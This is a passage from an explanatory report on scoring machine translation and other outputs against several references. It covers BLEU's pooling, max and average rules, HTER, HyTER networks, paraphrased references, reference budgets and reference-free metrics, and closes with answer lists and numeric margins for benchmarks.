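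For each length, the evaluator calculates a *precision*, which is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. To prevent a system from getting a high precision by repeating a common word, BLEU clips the count of each n-gram at the highest count in any one reference. Suppose the references are "the cat is on the mat" and "there is a cat on the mat", and a system outputs the word "the" seven times. Without clipping, the precision would be 7/7, because all seven words occur in the references. But "the" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so only two of the seven words count, and the precision is 2/7.

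For a whole test set, the evaluator adds up the clipped matches in all sentences and divides by the number of n-grams in all outputs:

pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all sentences) / (n-grams in all outputs)

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system that outputs only high-confidence words makes few mistakes. Evaluators usually guard against this with *recall*, the share of the reference's words that the output contains. But Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, explain that recall has no clear meaning when an output is compared with several references. For example, if one reference uses "postponed" and another uses "put off", a translation doesn't need to contain both.

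BLEU uses a *brevity penalty* instead. Let c be the total length of the outputs. For each sentence, the evaluator finds the reference whose length is closest to the output's, and r is the sum of those reference lengths. The penalty BP is 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. (Evaluations by NIST, the US standards agency, used the shortest reference until 2009, which was kinder to short outputs.)

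The final score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though many people multiply it by 100. BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its terms is zero, and a single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence. Banerjee and Lavie warn that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason. The designers intended BLEU for whole test sets, where zeros are rare.

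The original study used four references per sentence. To find out whether one would be enough, Papineni and colleagues picked one of the four at random for each of 40 news stories and rescored three translation systems and two human translators. The ranking of the five stayed the same. They concluded that one reference per sentence is enough for a large test set, as long as the references don't all come from the same translator.

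BLEU's designers meant it to be used with several references, but Zouhar and Bojar (2024) note in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* that people have rarely used it that way. BLEU scores change with the number of references, even if the ranking of systems does not. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) used BLEU to score human translations of Arabic sentences, which averaged about 40 out of 100 against one reference and about 59 against three. A BLEU score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many references were used.

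### A worked example

Suppose a system outputs "the meeting was postponed to Friday", and the evaluator has two references:

- Reference 1: "the meeting was put off until Friday"
- Reference 2: "they postponed the meeting to Friday"

To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only one- and two-word sequences, so the score is BP × √(p₁ × p₂). The output has six words and five two-word sequences.

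| References used | p₁ | p₂ | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Reference 2 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Both | 6/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.77 |

Reference 1 lacks "postponed" and "to". It is also one word longer than the output, so the penalty is e^(1 − 7/6), or 0.85. Reference 2 lacks only "was". Every word of the output appears in at least one of the two references. Three of its two-word sequences do too: "the meeting" is in both references, "meeting was" only in the first and "to Friday" only in the second.

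The joint score of 0.77 is higher than either separate score because BLEU pools the references and gives credit for fragments from each. That is fair here, since the output is a good translation that combines the wording of the two. But BLEU doesn't check whether the fragments fit together. The output "they postponed the meeting was put off until Friday" scores a perfect 1.00, well above the correct translation, because every word and every two-word sequence in it occurs in one of the references.

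Counting longer sequences doesn't solve the problem in this case. With the usual lengths of one to four words, the garbled sentence still scores 0.96 because only one of its six four-word sequences is missing from the references. The correct translation scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with either reference.

Callison-Burch and colleagues did the same with a real output from a 2005 evaluation, which had four references. They built a string that begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take" and has exactly as many matching n-grams as the system's translation, so BLEU gives it the same score. They also showed that one could cut the system's translation wherever a two-word sequence matched no reference and shuffle the pieces in at least 40,320 ways without lowering the score. They constructed these strings by hand and call the point theoretical. The risk of nonsensical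 mixtures grows with the number of references, because each one adds fragments that can match. But a system that writes fluent sentences would seldom produce such a mixture, and the closer an output comes to one of the references, the fewer ways there are to shuffle it.

### Taking the maximum or the average

Instead of pooling, an evaluator can score the output against each reference separately, then keep the maximum (the best-match rule from the first section) or take the average. In the worked example, the correct translation scores 0.44 and 0.58, so its maximum is 0.58 and its average is 0.51. The rules also give different results for the garbled sentence and for a system that outputs reference 1 word for word:

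| Output | Pooling | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation in new words | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Exact copy of reference 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Garbled mixture | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Pooling gives an output credit for phrases that any of the translators used. Of the three methods, it gives the most credit to a correct translation in new words, but it scores the garbled mixture the same as a perfect copy.

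The maximum rewards closeness to one complete translation. It distinguishes the copy from the mixture because "they postponed" doesn't occur in reference 1. It still ranks the mixture above the correct translation, because the mixture contains all of reference 1 and the correct translation uses words that reference 1 lacks. No combination rule can correct for a translation that is missing from the set of references.

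The average rewards wording that the translators have in common. Even an exact copy of reference 1 scores only 0.63, because it differs so much from reference 2, and the garbled mixture scores within 0.02 of that. This is a drawback when the references are all good translations that differ from each other, because a system can't match all of them at once and scores highest with the most typical wording.

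Brew and Thompson's 1994 paper, *Automatic Evaluation of Computer Generated Text*, assumed that good translations resemble each other more than bad ones do. In one experiment, they took people's ratings of ten translations, kept only the distances between them, and used a statistical procedure to arrange the translations on a line. The procedure put one excellent translation at the bottom, because the distances showed that it was unusual but not whether it was unusually good or bad. Removing that translation raised the rank correlation between the line and the ratings from 0.41 to 0.95.

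Many metrics use the maximum or something close to it. METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie designed partly to bring back recall, scores an output against each reference and keeps the best result. Each comparison involves only one reference, so recall is meaningful again. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) applies the same rule to chatbot replies, with the average as an alternative. For ROUGE-L, however, it combines the highest precision and the highest recall over all the references. These can come from two different references, so the score still pools the references slightly.

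Evidence on which rule works best is mixed. Thompson compared each of his 44 translations with the other 43 and found no significant difference between using the distance to the nearest one and using the average distance. A third method, which let each clause match a clause from any of the other translations, did significantly better. This is a form of pooling, but unlike BLEU, it required the matched clauses to come in roughly the right order. Zouhar and Bojar found practically no difference between using the maximum and using the average for English-to-Czech translation. In *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023), which used references written by language models, using the maximum improved the metrics and the other rules made them worse.

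The last result may have occurred because some of the model-written references were poor. A poor reference lowers the average score of every good output, but it doesn't affect the maximum unless an output resembles it. However, if a system makes the same mistake as a reference, taking the maximum gives the output full credit.

Adding another reference can raise the maximum but never lower it. If some items in a benchmark have five references and others have one, systems will tend to score higher on the items with five, even if those items are no easier.

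More references do not always make BLEU a better guide to quality. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) found in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that adding references did not improve BLEU's agreement with human judges on high-quality translations.

### Writing the nearest correct translation

Taking the maximum score across references would work well if the evaluator had every correct translation of a sentence, because a correct output would match one of them exactly and an incorrect output would match none. Two or four references are far from a complete set. One alternative is to have a person read the output and then write the correct translation nearest to it.

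Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) tested a metric called Translation Edit Rate (TER) in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. TER counts the edits needed to turn an output into the closest reference and divides the count by the average length of the references. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. In the human version, HTER, an English speaker corrects the output with as few changes as possible until it is fluent and means the same as the existing references. The corrected sentence then replaces the closest reference in the calculation.

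Output from the two systems in the study needed edits equal to 49.6% of the reference length when scored against four ordinary references, and 33.5% when scored against one tailored reference. About a third of the apparent errors therefore came from gaps in the reference set. For example, one output contained "dead bodies", a correct translation from the Arabic that differed from both references shown for that sentence.

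An annotator needed three to seven minutes per sentence to write a tailored reference. Each reference fits only one output, so someone must write another whenever a system translates the sentence differently.

### Networks with billions of translations

Dreyer and Marcu tried to collect the correct translations in advance. They argued that BLEU and similar metrics measure the distance between a translation and its references well enough, and fail because they have too few references. Nobody can type out every translation of a sentence, but a person can list the alternatives for each phrase and let a computer combine them.

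Their annotators built translations up from short phrases. For the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano", an annotator first enters translations of "primer ministro", such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government". The tool stores these on a card, which the annotator can then use in larger patterns, such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". Each pattern automatically covers every alternative on the card. The result is a network in which every path from start to end is a complete translation.

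The number of paths grows quickly because the choices multiply. If a sentence has ten places with eight alternatives each, the annotator types only 80 phrases, but they combine into 8¹⁰ translations, or just over a billion.

Dreyer and Marcu built networks for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences with an average length of 24 words. The median network by a single annotator had 1.5 million paths for Arabic and 5.2 million for Chinese. English speakers who could see four human translations produced the largest networks, with medians of 590 million paths for Arabic and 7.8 billion for Chinese. Combining all the annotators' networks for each sentence raised the medians to 21 billion for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese.

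They also tried a finer way of merging networks, which combines parts of different translations into new ones. If one annotator wrote "practically zero" and another wrote "the approval level", the merged network can contain "the approval level was practically zero", which neither of them wrote. As a safeguard, the computer merges two sets of phrases only if they translate the same part of the source sentence and already share at least one phrase. This method raised the medians to 210 billion and 850 billion.

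To score an output, the computer finds the path that needs the fewest edits and divides the number of edits by the length of that path. In symbols, for an output x and a set Y of correct translations:

HyTER(x, Y) = (fewest edits from x to any y in Y) / (words in that y)

A perfect translation scores 0. The computer searches for the shortest route through the network, so it doesn't have to list the billions of paths. The search took 30 milliseconds per sentence on one annotator's network and 285 on the combined ones. A version of the metric also lets words move within a short window, but it didn't give consistently better results, probably because the networks already contained most of the possible orders.

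A small network reverses BLEU's ranking of the two candidate translations in the meeting example. Suppose it allows "the meeting" or "the session", then "was", then "postponed" or "put off", then "to" or "until", and then "Friday", which makes eight translations. "The meeting was postponed to Friday" is one of them, so it scores 0, the best possible result. The garbled mixture needs two deletions to become "the meeting was put off until Friday". That translation has seven words, so the mixture scores 2/7, or 0.29.

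### What the networks miss

Dreyer and Marcu were disappointed when they tested their networks on human translations that the networks did not already contain. On average, the nearest path in the network differed from such a translation by 19% of its words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the differences were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that", or another spelling of a name.

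Most of this distance probably comes from gaps in the networks rather than bad translations. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst), human judges gave the human translations about 5, while HyTER gave them 18 for Arabic and 28 for Chinese. Scoring against 20 billion translations can therefore still penalize a good translation for one word in five. The number of paths is a poor measure of coverage, because one more synonym can double the count while adding only one new phrase.

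Networks can also contain wrong translations. If someone adds "moved" to the little network above, it will accept "the meeting was moved until Friday". Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the 1,836 paths closest to a human or machine translation, and 90% of those paths were each accepted as grammatical by at least one speaker. That test is lenient, and because it covers only grammar, it doesn't show how many paths changed the meaning.

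Despite these faults, HyTER separated human from machine translations better than the other automatic metrics did. Its average error score for machine output was about 1.9 times its score for human translations, compared with 1.4 for BLEU with three references. Its advantage was less consistent on individual sentences, where Dreyer and Marcu used HTER as the standard. On Chinese sentences, HyTER's correlation with HTER was 0.71, against 0.61 for BLEU with four references. On Arabic sentences, BLEU was slightly ahead, at 0.68 to 0.64.

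### A notation for Czech

Free combination works tolerably in English but fails in languages where words change form to agree with each other. In *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (2013), Bojar, Macháček and colleagues tried Dreyer and Marcu's tool on Czech and found it cumbersome. Their example is "The city council approved a new regulation." One Czech phrase for "city council" is feminine and another is neuter, and the verb must agree with whichever the translator chooses. Each of three possible verbs also requires a different grammatical case for "regulation", and the form of "new" depends on that case and the noun's gender.

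They therefore attached conditions to the building blocks. Each block, which they call a bubble, lists the source words it covers, the conditions it meets and its possible translations. A translation can include slots that accept only certain other bubbles. For instance, one Czech verb for "approved" has a slot for a translation of "regulation" in the accusative case. The computer then generates every combination that satisfies the conditions and covers the whole source sentence.

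Six translators applied this method to 50 sentences from news articles. Those who wrote the bubbles in the programming language Prolog produced an average of 255,000 translations per sentence, and those who used a web page produced about 49,000. Together they produced more than nine million.

Two translators worked independently on 25 of the sentences. On average, only 4.4% of the translations that either produced appeared in both sets. This is partly because the sets differed in size, since a set of 50,000 can't overlap with a set of 250,000 by more than 20%. But 4.4% is still low, and it suggests that each translator found only a small part of the possible translations.

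Bojar and colleagues also measured how different two correct translations of one sentence can be. Their similarity score is 1 minus the number of edits between two strings divided by the length of the longer one, so identical strings score 1. They sampled pairs of translations for each sentence and kept the least similar pair, and those pairs scored 0.24 on average. An evaluator who had only one translation from such a pair would see little resemblance to the other, although both were correct.

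With a large set of references, a system's output can be scored against a closer match. By the same measure, output from one of the best systems had a similarity of 0.55 to the official reference and 0.65 to the nearest translation in the large set. That translation was as close to the output as references that people had made by correcting a similar system's output, even though the translators who built the large set had seen no system output.

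Bojar and colleagues also used their translations as ordinary references for BLEU, with up to 50,000 per sentence. BLEU's agreement with human rankings of the systems improved at first but levelled off at around 5,000 references. They suggest this happened because BLEU has its own limits and because the set still missed many good translations.

### What the annotation cost

A typical Czech sentence took translators between one and two hours, and they had instructions to stop after two. HyTER took each annotator two to two and a half hours per sentence. Dreyer and Marcu found that adding a third annotator changed the scores by no more than 1%, and recommended using two or three annotators per sentence, for a total of 4 to 7.5 hours.

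HTER takes less time for a single evaluation. If each tailored reference takes five minutes, a HyTER network saves time only after about 50 to 90 different outputs for the same sentence. A long-running competition with many systems might produce that many, but a team testing a few versions of one system probably won't.

Bojar and colleagues took their 50 sentences from a competition test set of 3,003. They estimate that translating the whole set once takes about 200 hours, the same time two annotators would need to produce large reference sets for just 50 sentences. Building HyTER networks for all 3,003 would take between 12,000 and 22,500 hours. Bojar and colleagues did get better agreement with human rankings from the 50 sentences than from the full set with one reference each, but they did not claim that this was the better use of 200 hours, because their translators had been able to consult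 several existing translations of every sentence.

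## Choosing how many references to collect, and of what kind

Few evaluators can afford thousands of references per sentence, so most have to decide whether to buy one translation or several, whether to pay for better translators, and how many sentences to cover. To compare these options, researchers ask people to rate the outputs of translation systems. They then score the same outputs against each set of references and check which set's scores rank the systems most like the human ratings do.

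*Kendall's tau* is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). If there are no ties, a tau of 0.72 means the rankings agree on 86% of pairs.

The pairs can be whole systems or translations of a single sentence, and agreement is usually much lower for single sentences. A system may happen to choose the same word as the reference in one sentence and a different but equally good word in the next. Over thousands of sentences this luck mostly evens out, but it can decide the score of a single sentence.

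### One paraphrase or four references

Freitag and colleagues studied 22 English-to-German systems from the 2019 competition at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. The test set had 1,997 sentences with one reference each. Ten professional linguists wrote a second translation of every sentence without machine translation, and other linguists paraphrased both translations.

In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists made only small changes, so the final instructions told them to use synonyms and different sentence structures to change as much as they could without altering the meaning. In the usual German translation of one headline, the bells of St Martin's fall silent because churches in Harlem have problems. In one paraphrase, the problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells.

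Freitag and colleagues scored all 22 systems with BLEU against each set of references and compared the results with WMT's human ratings. They also had people rate the references themselves from 0 to 100 for how well they expressed the meaning of the source:

| References | Rating of the references | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
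| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Both translations, pooled | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases, pooled | – | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | – | 0.75 |
| Better-rated translation for each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better-rated paraphrase for each sentence | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated of all four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

The 22 systems form 231 pairs. If ties are ignored, BLEU ordered about 199 of them correctly with the original reference, 207 with its paraphrase and 202 with all four references pooled. These differences look small because the systems varied widely in quality, and almost any metric can separate the best from the worst. The choice of reference matters more among the best systems. Human raters put Facebook's system first. Among the seven systems they rated highest, BLEU placed it sixth with the original reference and first with the paraphrase, though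 only by 0.2 points.

Paraphrasing the reference also reduced that system's BLEU score from 43.6 to 15.1. With the original reference, the most frequent four-word match was a stock phrase meaning "he said", including its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Paraphrasing removed many matches that came from copying the English sentence structure, so more of the remaining matches reflected the content.

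This also helps explain why pooling didn't work. Human translations often show traces of the source language, such as its word order, which researchers call *translationese*. Two ordinary translators tend to leave the same traces, so pooling their translations still favours systems that leave them too. Adding the paraphrases changed little, because most of the word sequences in the systems' output that matched the paraphrases also matched the ordinary translations.

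Instead of pooling references, Freitag and colleagues kept only the one with the highest human rating for each sentence. With the two ordinary translations, this gave a tau of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for pooling. The selected references also had a higher average rating than either full set, partly because choosing the higher of two noisy ratings automatically raises the average. Selection didn't give a higher tau than the paraphrase of the original, which raters considered less accurate than either translation, so a better translation isn't always a better basis for scores.

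Selecting the better translation also did not remove the bias toward translationese. Freitag and colleagues compared a basic system with two others designed to produce more natural German. One of these had a second model that rewrote its output, and the other (the "back-translation" system) had learned from extra German text paired with machine-made English. People preferred both to the basic system, but BLEU put the three systems in the right order only when all the references were paraphrases:

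| | Basic system | With rewriting | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better-rated translation | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of the original | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

A team relying on the original reference would have rejected both improvements. The paraphrase gives the right order, but its gaps of 0.2 points are too small to settle a close comparison on their own.

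Freitag and colleagues recommended using a single paraphrased reference. Combining the better-rated paraphrases gave slightly better results with metrics that compare word meanings, but cost more than twice as much. In a second test, on the 2018 competition, a paraphrase raised BLEU's tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

### Four Czech references

Zouhar and Bojar reached a more favourable conclusion about using several references. They used English news sentences from the 2020 WMT competition, with four Czech translations of each. They compared the human and automatic rankings of translations of the same sentence, using only pairs whose human scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100. Tau in this table is the average for six metrics, and BLEU is the average score of the same system outputs:

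| Reference | Translators | Tau | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Standard agency | 0.129 | 24.2 |
| R2 | Standard agency | 0.141 | 31.5 |
| R3 | High-quality agency | 0.154 | 37.1 |
| R4 | Translation scholars | 0.147 | 27.3 |

Averaging each metric's scores over the four references raised tau to 0.166, and taking the maximum raised it to 0.165. Both are higher than the tau for the best single reference, but a tau of 0.166 still means the metrics put only about 58% of pairs in the right order.

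The translation scholars produced the best and most expensive translations, but not the most useful references. They often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made it harder for metrics to match the systems' more literal output. R1, the least useful reference, was largely an edited version of one competing system's output. Its low tau may reflect a bias toward that system as well as poor translation, so it is weak evidence about cheap human translation in general.

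Laypeople, students and professional translators also edited the references. Zouhar and Bojar drew random sets from all the original and edited versions and found that tau rose until each sentence had about seven references. Some of the seven were edited versions of the same translation, so seven independent translations might have helped more.

The BLEU column shows how much a score can depend on the reference. Replacing R1 with R3 adds 12.9 points, even though the systems' outputs stay the same. The effect can be much larger for single sentences. When Zouhar and Bojar compared one system's translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" with each of thirteen good translations, the BLEU scores ranged from 10 to 100.

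A high BLEU score is not evidence that the reference is good. In the Czech data, R3 gave the highest BLEU score and tau, but paraphrasing the German reference cut BLEU scores by about two thirds and improved the ranking.

### Why the results differ

The two studies asked different questions. For a single sentence's score, a second reference can help if the first translator happened to choose different words from a good machine translation. In a ranking of whole systems, most of these chance mismatches average out over 1,997 sentences. Any bias the translators share remains, and adding another translator with the same habits doesn't reduce it. Zouhar and Bojar had too few sentences to test rankings of whole systems.

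This difference may also explain why rewording helped in German but the scholars' restructuring did not help in Czech. A heavily reworded reference matches only a few of a system's phrases, so the matches in a single sentence are a noisy measure of quality. Over a large test set the matches add up, and fewer of them are stock phrases. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same data at both the sentence and test-set levels.

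Freitag and colleagues pooled references or selected the best-rated one, while Zouhar and Bojar averaged the scores or took the maximum. The German results therefore don't show whether averaging would have improved the ranking of systems.

The benefit of extra references also depends on the metric, and is smaller when the metric already accepts synonyms. In the Czech data, BLEU's tau rose from 0.109 with its best single reference to 0.134 with the average of all four. The tau of COMET-22, a neural metric that can recognise different wordings of the same meaning, rose only from 0.195 to 0.199, and taking the maximum instead of the average lowered it to 0.192.

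In summarisation, adding references can help a neural metric more than a word-matching one. *References Matter* (2025) reports that metrics agreed steadily better with human ratings on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, as the number of human-written references grew. BLEURT, a neural metric, usually did worse than the word-matching metric ROUGE with one reference but overtook word-matching metrics with more. An evaluator who compares metrics using only one reference may therefore choose the wrong metric.

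### Better references or more sentences

The money for a second reference could instead pay for translations of new sentences. Zouhar and Bojar cite a 2013 study of large Czech reference sets, in which Bojar and colleagues found that 100–200 sentences with six or seven references each could be about as useful as 3,000 sentences with one. The smaller test set needs 600–1,400 translations, less than half as many as the larger one. But the study used BLEU and an older generation of translation systems, and a test of 150 sentences covers far fewer topics and kinds of text than a test of 3,000.

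Zouhar and Bojar also propose a way to divide a budget. The evaluator gives each type of translator a cost and a usefulness score. A program first assigns the cheapest translation to every sentence. It then repeatedly adds another reference to some sentence or replaces a reference with a more useful one, until the money runs out. A setting controls how often it replaces rather than adds, and the evaluator can try several values to see which gives the best agreement with human ratings.

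For their experiment, they assumed that R1 and R2 cost one unit per sentence, R3 two and R4 three. Their results for averaged scores show what different budgets could buy:

| References for every sentence | Cost per sentence | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | 1 | 0.141 |
| R1 and R2 | 2 | 0.145 |
| R3 | 2 | 0.154 |
| R4 | 3 | 0.147 |
| R2 and R3 | 3 | 0.166 |
| All four | 7 | 0.166 |

With a budget of two units, one good reference is better than two cheap ones. With three units, R2 and R3 together do as well as all four references, which cost more than twice as much. Evaluators can also buy better translations for only some of the sentences. When Zouhar and Bojar mixed references from different translators across the test set, agreement improved roughly in proportion to the share of better references.

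The method's weakness is that the evaluator must know in advance how useful each translator's work will be. Zouhar and Bojar took those values from the same data they used to test the method. They scored R3 above R4, and an evaluator going by price or reputation would probably have ranked the two the other way round. A new project would need a pilot in which people rate some outputs and the evaluator checks which references give scores that match those ratings.

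### Metrics that do without references

Many evaluators now use *learned metrics*, models trained on past human ratings of translations. Such a metric can predict the rating a person would give from the source sentence, the output and a reference. A *reference-free* metric, also called quality estimation, uses only the source and the output. Evaluators can also use a general language model to grade a translation or mark its errors. Two very different translations can then both get full marks, as with programs scored by tests.

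Human choices still affect the result through the training ratings or the instructions to the model. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026) had GPT-5.2 mark errors in English-to-Russian translations using different sets of instructions. Its agreement with professional linguists ranged from 27.0 to 39.3 out of 100. A later setup that combined three models reached 52.1, compared with 45.5 among the linguists themselves, and cost about a twentieth as much as expert annotation. The linguists were still better at judging which of two translations had less serious errors overall, with 75.3% agreement against 69.3%.

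An evaluator can measure what a reference adds by running the same metric with and without one. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on 2024 data. It used a version of Google's learned metric MetricX-25 that was trained to work either way. On average over nine language pairs, the metric judged pairs of translations of the same text correctly 54.9% of the time with a reference and 54.1% without. For English to Spanish, it was slightly more accurate without a reference.

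The 2025 WMT competition for evaluation methods included 14 language pairs with professional human references. This table gives some of the results from Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Both columns measure agreement with human ratings, and higher is better. The measure for whole systems also takes into account how certain each difference is:

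| Metric | Reference | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (compares word meanings) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (compares character sequences) | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| TASER (a reasoning model) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |

In scoring whole systems, GPT-4.1 did as well without a reference as the best metric did with one. In scoring single passages, simple metrics that use references did better. Lavie and colleagues took this as evidence that references still help, but they were surprised that the simple metrics did so well and called for further analysis. The passages were longer, harder and fewer than in earlier years, which may partly explain the result.

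Both TASER and MetricX-25 scored higher with references, but part of TASER's gain must have another cause. Its developers also submitted scores from its reference-based version for two language pairs that had no references, and that version still beat the reference-free one on single passages, by 0.528 to 0.493. That gap of 0.035 is more than two thirds of the 0.050 gap in the table.

In 2026, WMT stopped relying on translations that people had written from scratch. According to its instructions to entrants, any references would be machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that a reference-free method using the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.920 for whole systems, close to the best entrant's 0.924, and that all the evaluators based on large language models clearly beat chrF and the older learned metrics. This is strong evidence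 that system rankings no longer need references, but it doesn't show how much a careful human translation would have added.

Reference-free metrics also have weaknesses. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that they score systems very close together. Human ratings spread the systems over about 12% of the scale, but one reference-free version of MetricX spread them over only 3.4%, so a small fluctuation could change the ranking.

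Reference-free metrics can also miss that a translation is in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, describe making references for 16 language pairs at WMT26. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document, and reference-free metrics helped select one. A language checker flagged 154 of the first 3,277 selections as being in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly. For English to Kazakh, 54 of 198 selections were in another language, nearly always Russian. Penalizing translations in the wrong language removed the problem. But human raters later scored the finished references up to 17 points out of 100 below the strongest competing systems in some language pairs.

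### When the output is better than the reference

A metric that measures similarity to a reference translation penalizes improvements on that reference. For instance, a system that correctly translates a word the translator got wrong scores lower than one that copies the mistake. This mattered less when systems were clearly worse than human translators.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT campaigns in which raters had marked errors in the human references as well as in the systems' outputs. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year, the Japanese-to-Chinese reference came second, the English-to-Spanish one eighth, and the two English-to-German ones sixth and ninth. Across the three years, raters marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the reference passages, depending on the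 language pair.

Three language pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and reference quality also varied before 2024. The exception in 2023 was a Chinese-to-English reference that ranked twelfth of sixteen. Still, in all three 2024 pairs, a metric based on closeness to the reference would have rewarded the best system for resembling a worse translation.

Kim and colleagues introduced seven kinds of error into good references to test which ones metrics detect, then scored the same translations against both versions. The five metrics that use references detected most of the errors but often missed a changed name, such as "Pablo Picasso" in place of "Vicente Siso". XCOMET and MetricX-24, the two most robust metrics, scored the translation higher against the reference with the wrong name in 27% and 23% of passages, respectively. Among nine systems, changed names reversed the ranking of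 up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

The result for chrF is harder to interpret. Changing names raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points out of 100. A wrong name should normally reduce the overlap between an output and the reference, so the GPT-5.5 model that inserted the names may have changed other wording too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its edits may have a distinctive style. The size of the effect, and perhaps some of the ranking reversals, may therefore not apply to errors that human translators make.

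They also tried a more natural test with the two English-to-German references from 2024, scoring one against the other as if it were a system's output. They kept 288 passages in which the scored translation had no marked errors. chrF's correlation with human ratings was 0.14 when the other reference also had no marked errors and −0.16 when it had some. Both correlations are weak, and translations without marked errors differ little in quality, so a metric has little to detect. MetricX-24's correlation hardly changed, from 0.26 to 0.24.

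Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a reference-free score next to the reference-based one. A large gap between the two was a fairly good sign that part of a reference was untranslated or belonged to another sentence. With XCOMET, the gap was no better than chance at detecting changed names, so someone still has to check names against the source.

### Deciding what to collect

Before paying for more references, an evaluator can mix a sample of the existing ones with the systems' outputs and have people rate both without knowing which is which. If the best systems' outputs are rated as highly as the references, more references of the same quality won't show which of those systems is best. The money is then better spent on human ratings, or on a reference-free metric checked against such ratings. References can still help catch gross failures, such as output in Russian instead of Kazakh,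 because even fluent Russian will share few words with a Kazakh reference.

If the references are clearly better, which to collect depends on how they will be used. A team using a word-matching metric to choose between systems has good reason to start with one heavily reworded reference, especially when some systems produce more natural language than others. Someone should check each paraphrase against the source, because linguists who try to reword as much as possible may also change the meaning.

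A team that needs scores for individual sentences, for instance to find sentences to correct, has more to gain from a second or third independent translation. It can average the scores across references or take the highest. If its metric already recognises synonyms, the team should test whether the extra references still help.

Anyone publishing a score should report how many references were used, who or what produced them, and the rule for combining them. Otherwise a reader could mistake the 12.9-point BLEU difference between two Czech references for a difference between two systems.

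## Scoring labels, short answers and code when several answers are acceptable

A translation can partly match a reference, but many benchmark items ask for a category, a number or a working program. To accept more than one answer to such an item, an evaluator can list the acceptable answers, allow a margin around a number, compare the output with a group of people's votes, apply a rubric, or run tests.

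### Lists and margins

The simplest rule is to store a set of acceptable answers for each item and score an output 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it isn't. For "When did the First World War end?", the set might be {1918, November 1918, 11 November 1918}. This is the best-match rule from translation, with exact match as the metric. It is sound only if the set is complete and every answer in it is equally good. A system that answers "late 1918" scores 0 until someone adds that phrase to the set.

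If the list comes from annotators, it needs a rule for how many votes an answer must get. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) counts an emotion as present in a text if at least one annotator chose it. This preserves minority readings, but it also admits mistakes, and more of them as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator has a 5% chance of ticking a particular wrong label, the label enters the list 14% of the time with three annotators and 64% of the time with twenty. Requiring a fifth of the votes would prevent most of these errors, but it would also exclude any reading chosen by less than a fifth of the annotators.

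For numbers, the evaluator can accept any answer y within a fixed fraction t of the reference r:

|y − r| ≤ t × |r|

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of web research tasks, mostly about companies and industries. It accepts a 10% error for ratios and amounts of money. If the reference is $50 million, any figure from $45 million to $55 million gets full credit. For percentages, the margin is two percentage points either way, which is strict for a share of 60% but generous for a share of 3%, where anything from 1% to 5% passes.

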